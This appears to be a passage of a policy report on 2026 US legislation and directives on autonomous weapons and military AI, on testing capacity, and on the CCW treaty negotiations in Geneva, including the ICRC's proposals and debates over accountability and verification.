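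Most of the money has not arrived. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that $53.6 billion for drones sat in a separate package that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes. On 5 December the White House budget director acknowledged that this was probably no longer possible, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*. Senate appropriators have offered the group an additional $3 billion through the regular budget (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*), which would still be more than 13 times its 2026 budget.

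President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review of the new version every year. The order does not specify whether the rules should become looser or stricter. It calls for reliable and controllable systems, but also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The order, which Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations have assessed, puts accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

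News searches covering September to early December found no reissued directive, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. The department could have revised it without an announcement, which is how it approved new doctrine on choosing targets in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's statement that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The department told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

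### The Senate and House bills

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence act, the annual law that sets military policy. Democrats wrote most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would make the existing senior review a legal requirement and add more specific duties.

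| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", undefined | Same phrase, plus systems that operators can supervise |
| Stopping an attack | Weapon breaks off or asks for instructions if it cannot keep to its limits | Operators have a means to intervene or terminate |
| Manual fallback | No specific duty | Fail-safe that enables manual control |
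| Records | Technology and data sources that staff can audit | Records of target-selection data and logic |
| Incidents | Monitoring of each system | Repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No use of AI or autonomy to decide on a launch or detonation |

The committee's text largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senator Mark Kelly, who wrote part of it, wanted to protect the human role from the June order. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that his provision would effectively override that order. The department could still revise the directive, but it could not drop duties that Congress had written into law.

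Records of target selection would provide the kind of information that investigators lacked in Zaporizhzhia, even if the records showed only which software version and target list a drone carried at launch. With a central repository, the pre-war warnings about Patriot's software might have reached the people who trained its crews, but only if somebody had the authority to act on them.

Requirements for supervision and termination are harder to apply to a weapon that may lose its radio link. If operators had to be able to stop an attack until the moment of impact, the law would prohibit the terminal guidance that lets Ukrainian drones fly through jamming. If the weapon only had to accept a stop command while the link works, the requirement would add little protection in the seconds when civilians are most likely to appear unnoticed. A workable compromise would be to require the weapon to abort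 when it loses its link, unless a person has already chosen the specific target.

The nuclear ban would prevent AI only from making the decision to launch. AI could still recommend targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed forbidding such recommendations in a separate bill, but the committee did not include her proposal. Automation bias could therefore still affect a nuclear decision that a person formally makes.

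The House bill would set up a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI-related problems across the department, according to MeriTalk. The programme would cover AI in general, from development and purchasing to operation, so it might capture problems with Maven as well as with weapons. It is unclear whether an incident like the strike on the Minab school would count as an AI-related problem, because the software apparently did not malfunction. The Senate's repository expressly includes near misses, which matter because serious accidents are rare. The two schemes could be combined, but reporting alone does not limit what a weapon may do. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds the same difference across the two bills. The House leans towards industry and innovation, while the Senate is at times more rigid and adds provisions on testing.

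Neither bill was law by 5 December. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the committee's version eight days earlier. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a combined bill that would fund the government beyond 11 December and might also include the defence act (Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators had not yet published its text, so it was unclear whether the weapons rules would remain.

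Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that lawmakers are increasingly worried that the defence act could fail to pass for the first time in decades. Any unpassed bill expires when the new Congress takes office on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, so they could reintroduce the Senate text.

### Who would do the testing

The Senate text would give much of the work to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons function as expected against an adapting enemy. But the Arms Control Association reports that the department's 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half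 its previous size.

If Congress had granted both requests, the autonomous warfare group's budget would have grown about 730-fold relative to the test office's. With the $3 billion that Senate appropriators offered, the relative growth would have been about 40-fold. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the armed services run most tests themselves and a thousand identical drones need no more design testing than ten. However, the workload does grow with the number of designs and software versions, because each needs its own evidence, and a smaller office can examine fewer of them.

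Trials in 2025 showed why autonomous systems need checking. In August, Reuters reported that two drone boats had collided during a Navy test off California. A boat made by BlackSea Technologies stalled, and while staff worked on a software fault, a boat made by Saronic hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Weeks before the collision, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error.

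The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen of about 30 drone boats running software from the company Anduril had stopped following commands in another Navy exercise. They shut down as a fail-safe, which left them adrift and in the way of other vessels. Fail-safes therefore need testing too, since stopping is not always safe. The newspaper also reported that a test of Anduril's counter-drone system had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril regards such failures as a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

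That is a reasonable defence of failures in trials, which are meant to find faults before weapons are used in war. The failures were mostly in control and navigation, so they do not show how often an American weapon would attack the wrong target. However, they show that connecting one company's boat to another company's software can create faults that testing each product separately might miss.

The department is setting up a different process for adopting new weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots, due to begin operating by October 2027. The project's leaders promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Frequent trials with real units could reveal problems that laboratory tests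 would miss. But competition scoring based on hits may not account for attacks on the wrong object, and combat evidence becomes available only after a weapon could have killed someone by mistake.

The Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own operational test authority (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). That would bring testers closer to users, but a command with a mission to field drones quickly would also be judging whether they were ready. An independent office is most useful in that situation. Congress may not create the command this year, but the project's leaders wrote on 30 November that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

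A Department of War memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how faster approval might work. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the department's October announcement. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test data where systems are comparable, and generally finish legal reviews within ten days. Reusing data saves effort when the new site resembles the old one, but results from an empty desert range are a poor guide to performance at a base beside a busy airport. Officials who refuse a request must also explain why in writing, which gives them a reason to approve doubtful cases.

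Other measures would add testing capacity, but they would not replace testers who can examine a particular weapon and report that it is not ready. The June order called for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days, and for an AI test range if Congress funds it. The 2026 defence act already requires a common framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

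### Ageing rules and competition with China

Critics of fixed rules argue that a law written in 2026 could fit the weapons of 2030 badly. Definitions are especially likely to become outdated. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's terms because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means. Drones that automatically reacquire targets already fit awkwardly into the directive's categories.

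The department has been slow to act despite this flexibility. It could have changed the directive at any time after 2012 but took more than ten years to revise it, and it appears to have missed the president's 90-day deadline. Congress can correct an outdated law through the defence act it normally passes every year, although the deadlock in 2026 shows that this opportunity is not guaranteed. The Senate's proposed duties to keep records and report incidents depend little on the technology. Congress could set such duties in law and leave test thresholds and technical definitions to a policy that the department reviews each year.

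The second objection is that limits would help China. Michael told the Senate hearing that China copies American AI models cheaply and strips out their safeguards, and he estimated the American lead at six to 12 months. The June order describes competitors as using military AI with little regard for human oversight. The same worry shapes the American position in the treaty talks in Geneva. If a Chinese drone can finish an attack under jamming and an American one has to turn back, the rule puts the American force at a real disadvantage.

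That argument is a reasonable objection to a strict supervision duty and to approvals that take years, but a much weaker objection to testing. A weapon that attacks its own side or shuts down in front of a convoy gives the United States no advantage over China, and commanders may stop using it, as they did with Patriot in 2003. Michael's evidence about copied models concerned their possible use in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. It does not show that China has weapons that choose targets reliably, or that skipping tests would help the United States build such weapons.

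## The negotiations for a treaty on autonomous weapons

American rules bind only American forces, so they cannot stop China or Russia from fielding weapons that the United States has given up. A treaty could do so if America's rivals joined and complied with it. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but they did not agree on whether it will be legally binding.

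### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that aims to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

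The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, says this gives every state an effective veto. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel take part in the talks because they cannot be outvoted.

Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. It bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the International Institute for Peace's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* points out that states outlawed them before anyone had fully developed them. But armies gave up little under the ban. None depended on blinding as a weapon, and they could keep using laser rangefinders and target markers, even if one of these blinded somebody by accident. By contrast, autonomous weapons already defend ships and bases, and several armies expect to rely on them heavily.

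The convention was less effective against weapons that armies valued. Its members restricted anti-personnel mines in 1996 but could not agree to ban them, so a group of states wrote a ban outside the convention the next year. The members also failed to agree on a ban on cluster munitions, and a group of states adopted one separately in 2008. Most of the world's states joined the mine ban, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and five of Russia's European neighbours have since left the mine ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made without the main military powers could have similar limits.

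### Twelve years of talks

Diplomats spent informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 mostly learning what autonomy was. States then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2021, several blocs had proposed bans. A ten-member bloc that included Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that are not predictable or reliable enough, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Other states thought existing law was sufficient.

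In 2023 the convention's members instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Both camps could accept this mandate because supporters of a treaty could regard the elements as a first draft, while opponents could regard them as guidance.

In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, more than 70 had done so, including 66 members of the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Those 66 made up just over half of the convention's members, but consensus requires every member to agree.

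### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, of which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is an automatic transcript. The elements define these weapons, confirm that humanitarian law applies to them, state related prohibitions, require human judgement and control, and set out measures on risk and responsibility.

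The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended (United Nations transcript). Much like Directive 3000.09, the definition excludes weapons aimed at a specific target or target group that people have chosen, but it covers weapons set to search for any tank.

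The exclusion for specific groups could be significant. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, describes weapons that release several smaller munitions over a group of vehicles, after which each munition selects its own target. The United States has used an air-dropped version, which would probably fall outside the definition as long as a person had chosen the group.

The main prohibitions restate existing law. States must not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They also must not use an autonomous weapon when they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" reflected only states' existing duties and that the text created no new ones.

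Much of the detail disappeared on the way. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from December 2025, went further on several points.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Military objects within a defined perimeter | Limit to inherently military targets removed by July |
| Making and transferring unlawful systems | States to refrain | Paragraph deleted |
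| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapon changing its own mission | No significant change without a human | Left for further talks |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Expected for significant changes | Left for further talks |
| Testing | Expected, with realistic simulations | Technical details left for further talks |

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because of a dispute over its verb. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. The rule on weapons that change their own missions seems to have been dropped even later. Türkiye was still commenting on it on the final afternoon,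 but a week later France listed the subject among the missing elements.

The change in the human role may also matter. In a statement on 1 September, Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). In the phrase that in den Bosch and the American delegate used after the adoption, "human" describes only the judgement. A state could argue that a software boundary that keeps a drone inside a certain valley is enough control.

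Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Still, agreeing on a definition was progress. The American delegate said the group had long been unable to agree on one, and no later rule could work without it.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, wants a treaty in two parts. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. The second would allow the rest, but with limits on their targets, where and for how long they operate, and how many attacks they make. People would also have to supervise them and be able to deactivate them.

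In August, ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One was a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target description represents a person. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines.

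The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, and it regains its protection when it returns to civilian service. A weapon that recognises buses cannot distinguish one in military use from one in civilian service by shape alone.

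The proposed restrictions would probably allow a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles, although it is an autonomous weapon when in automatic mode. This is because missiles are military by nature and carry no people, the gun's short range limits the area it covers, and the crew can switch it off.

The limit on duration would help most, because it gives the gun fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft an hour pass within range, and the gun misidentifies one in 10,000 as a missile. In automatic mode all day, it would face 480 aircraft and fire on one about every three weeks. If the crew used automatic mode only during a ten-minute attack, about three aircraft would pass, and the chance of a mistake would be about one in 3,000. These numbers are invented, and mistakes might be more likely during a real attack.

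The proposal would not make such errors unlawful in themselves. The ban on targeting people applies to what a weapon is designed to target, so a weapon designed to hit missiles would not breach it by hitting a piloted aircraft. The Patriot system could therefore still have shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 under these rules, unless the predictability requirement had made the US Army correct the known faults in the system's software.

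The ICRC's proposal would prohibit a quadcopter that searches a trench for ten minutes and attacks anyone it finds, no matter how small the area or short the flight. Suppose the trench holds 20 soldiers, of whom two are too badly wounded to fight and one is trying to surrender. Even if its software recognised every human being perfectly, the quadcopter would still attack three people whom the law protects. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations like these.

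The same drone might be lawful under the September elements, which contain no ban on targeting people. Its legality would therefore depend largely on whether the commander could anticipate and limit its effects.

One objection to the ban is that a mortar crew may lawfully shell the trench if only enemy fighters appear to be in it, even though a shell cannot recognise a raised hand either. A drone with a camera might one day do better. The comparison shows that some conceivable uses of an anti-personnel drone would be lawful. However, nobody has published evidence that a drone can reliably recognise surrender, and the ban would also address the danger of such drones reaching police forces and criminals. The ban makes most sense as a precaution, like the ban on mines.

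Under the limit to objects that are military by nature, a drone could not hunt by itself for the ordinary vans in which soldiers in Ukraine often travel. A person would have to select each van, which seems reasonable because software cannot tell who is inside.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules relatively soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, LB.ua reports, although its army relies heavily on drones.

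Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The American delegate said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applied, and called for several years of meetings, with smaller groups for legal and technical questions. India also wanted talks to continue and warned against stigmatising new technology. But Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions the last one had left open.

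Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The members agreed on a weaker mandate early on Saturday 21 November. It uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

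The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (A News). The consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked a negotiating mandate in 2026 could presumably block a protocol in 2028. Disputes over procedure also prevented the conference from formally reviewing how states were carrying out the existing protocols.

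Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that the General Assembly's First Committee had approved in October. In it, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, according to A News.

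The resolution went further than the previous year's, in which the UN General Assembly had only asked the convention's members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 163 governments that voted for it are not necessarily all ready to sign a treaty. The General Assembly has 193 members and decides by majority, and its resolutions do not oblige any state to accept binding limits. A vote in December 2024 had similar support, with 166 states in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against (Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*), but it did not lead to negotiations either.

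Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. A treaty written there could be stricter than anything the CCW produces, but it would bind only the states that joined. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned in September that separate forums could deepen divisions.

States could also combine legally binding and politically binding rules, and Switzerland is open to such a package. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that governments are weighing many options besides a treaty or nothing.

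### The accountability gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument for prohibition in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that using an autonomous weapon is unethical if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose such a weapon destroys a column of refugees that it took for troops. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and they could not foresee everything a machine that learns would do. The commander launched it but did not control what it attacked. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

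*Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) examines who can be held legally responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons. A commander who deliberately uses one to kill civilians is guilty of a crime, as with any other weapon. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about. But a machine cannot form criminal intent, so its mistake may not count as a subordinate's crime. The armed forces and their suppliers may also be immune if victims sue for damages.

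Opponents of new law reply that the people and states involved always remain responsible. A state answers for violations by its armed forces, whatever weapon they use. Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UN paper, likewise place the duty to obey the law on humans. If a commander sends a drone into a crowded town after testing it only in a desert, a court can judge that decision without attributing intent to the drone.

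This reply works for recklessness but less well for ordinary error. If a weapon wrongly attacks once in 1,000 missions and an army sends it on 5,000, the army should expect about five wrongful attacks, even if every commander follows the instructions. Whoever decided that this error rate was acceptable most deserves scrutiny, but existing law does not clearly identify that person.

Nobody appears to have been punished for the Patriot losses, which involved rule-based software, so the gap is not unique to AI. The law also tolerates some honest mistakes by soldiers, but autonomous weapons can repeat one person's misjudgement thousands of times.

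Without banning every autonomous weapon, a treaty could narrow the gap by requiring each state to name the official who accepts a weapon's error rate, to keep the test records and to investigate wrongful attacks. The December draft called for internal systems to investigate and report incidents, but France listed the practical side of accountability among the unfinished subjects. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) insists that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control. That is a good reason to require control over each use, but it does not show that a person must approve each shot.

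### Unpredictability and weapons reviews

A commander cannot judge whether an attack is lawful without knowing roughly what the weapon will do. Supporters of a treaty doubt that anyone can predict this for software that learns from data and is used in conditions its makers never tested.

Opponents answer that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers compare the weapon's expected effects with the law before the armed forces adopt it, and they can reject it or restrict its use. Unal and Richard suggest that states could also require companies, by contract, to review their own products.

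These reviews are useful but uneven. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Governments rarely publish their reviews, and no common standard sets how much test evidence a reviewing lawyer should see. The December draft called for testing but set no maximum failure rate, so two states could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

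Software updates also complicate legal review. If developers retrained a targeting model every week and each review took a month, every version would be replaced before its review was finished. One solution would be to run every version through the same tests and require a legal review only when its error rate rose or its list of targets changed. At the September meeting, states had not agreed on when a modified weapon needs a new review. The United States wanted more work on the question, and both it and India proposed that states exchange information about their national practice.

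A treaty could make reviews compulsory for every member, as Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) recommends. It could also require the people who use a weapon to understand what it will do where they use it. Even a careful laboratory review is of little help to an officer who has never learned that, for example, fog doubles the weapon's error rate. Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group named after the provision on weapons reviews, considered the lack of a clear rule requiring this understanding one of two major shortcomings in an earlier draft.

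### Dignity and accuracy

Many supporters of a ban believe it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, even if it chooses correctly. They argue that a machine treats a person as a pattern in sensor data, does not understand what a life is worth, and cannot feel reluctance or mercy.

The usual reply is that artillery shells and mines have no understanding either, and that people often kill out of fear or revenge. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, banning it to protect their dignity would mean that more of them died. Russia makes this kind of argument when it claims that such weapons could reduce harm.

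The reply depends on evidence that nobody has published for weapons that choose their own targets. A more accurate weapon could still do more harm if it made attacks cheaper and commanders ordered more of them. Suppose an army kills ten civilians in 100 attacks, and a new weapon halves that rate. If commanders then order 300 attacks, 15 civilians will die instead of ten. Knowing the weapon's accuracy isn't enough to judge whether the extra attacks are worth those deaths.

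The argument from dignity gives no reason to forbid a ship's gun from shooting down an unmanned missile. It applies most clearly to weapons that recognise people. Article 36 adds that biased software could make such weapons more dangerous for some groups than others, for example if the developers trained it mostly on images of young men with dark beards. The dignity argument therefore supports the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people better than it supports a ban on autonomy in general.

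### Proliferation and verification

The computer that lets a drone choose a target can cost a few hundred dollars. The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that armed groups and criminal organisations could find it increasingly easy to get autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC fears that police forces might use them too, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

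A treaty would not bind a criminal gang directly, but the states that join it could stop making and selling such weapons. The September text is now weaker on this point because it no longer includes the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Armenia also wanted the text to address the risk of diversion, in which weapons sold to one user end up with another. Controls would work better on finished weapons than on their parts, because farmers and film-makers use many of the same cameras and processors.

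The most serious practical objection to a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but two identical drones may carry different software. An update could also let a drone that needed a pilot choose its own targets, so examining the software once would not show what the army installed later. States are also unwilling to open their software to foreigners. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require it to share source code or training data.

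Armed forces could offer some evidence without disclosing their software. They could register a digital fingerprint of every version with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the program that does not reveal how the program works. If investigators recovered a weapon's computer after a suspicious attack, they could check whether its software matched a registered version and ask for the test records. This would fail if the explosion destroyed the computer, encryption prevented the comparison, or a state used an unregistered version.

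The blinding-laser protocol operates without inspectors, but its members give up little by obeying it. A state that secretly kept autonomous weapons, by contrast, might gain a large advantage, and its rivals might prepare to do the same. Rules about visible conduct would be easier to enforce. Selling thousands of anti-personnel drones leaves contracts and shipping records, and using them repeatedly in a city leaves witnesses. It would be much harder for outsiders to prove that no human had selected a particular truck as a target. A treaty could still influence the many armies that follow the law when they train soldiers and choose weapons, but it could not guarantee that their enemies were doing the same.

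### What the proposals leave out

The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a protocol might not cover an autonomous weapon that police use against a crowd. For that reason, Human Rights Watch wants the text to refer to human rights law. The proposals also leave out most drones that only follow a target a person has selected, even when jamming prevents anyone from calling off the attack.

The largest omission is software that only recommends targets, such as Israel's Lavender. The experts' definition and the ICRC's proposal would both exclude such software because they concern weapons that engage a target without human intervention.

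The ICRC's proposed treaty would ban an autonomous weapon in which a program marks 500 people as fighters and launches a missile at each of them. It would not cover the same program if an officer pressed a button to launch each missile without reading the evidence, even though the same people would die. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only for weapons that meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, which excludes tools whose main safeguard is a person's approval.

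One practical reason for this limit is that states needed more than a decade to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and a treaty on targeting software would have to distinguish such software from maps, databases and ordinary intelligence reports. Another is that the people who use these tools remain bound by humanitarian law, although it does not specify how much evidence an officer must examine or what records to keep. A 2023 American-led political declaration on military AI covers a wider range of systems, but it is voluntary.

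A separate protocol could regulate the approval of attacks without defining the software. When a program proposes a target, the protocol could require a named officer to check at least one recent source that the program had not used, and to record what that source showed, before any attack. At Minab, a recent satellite image would have been such a source.
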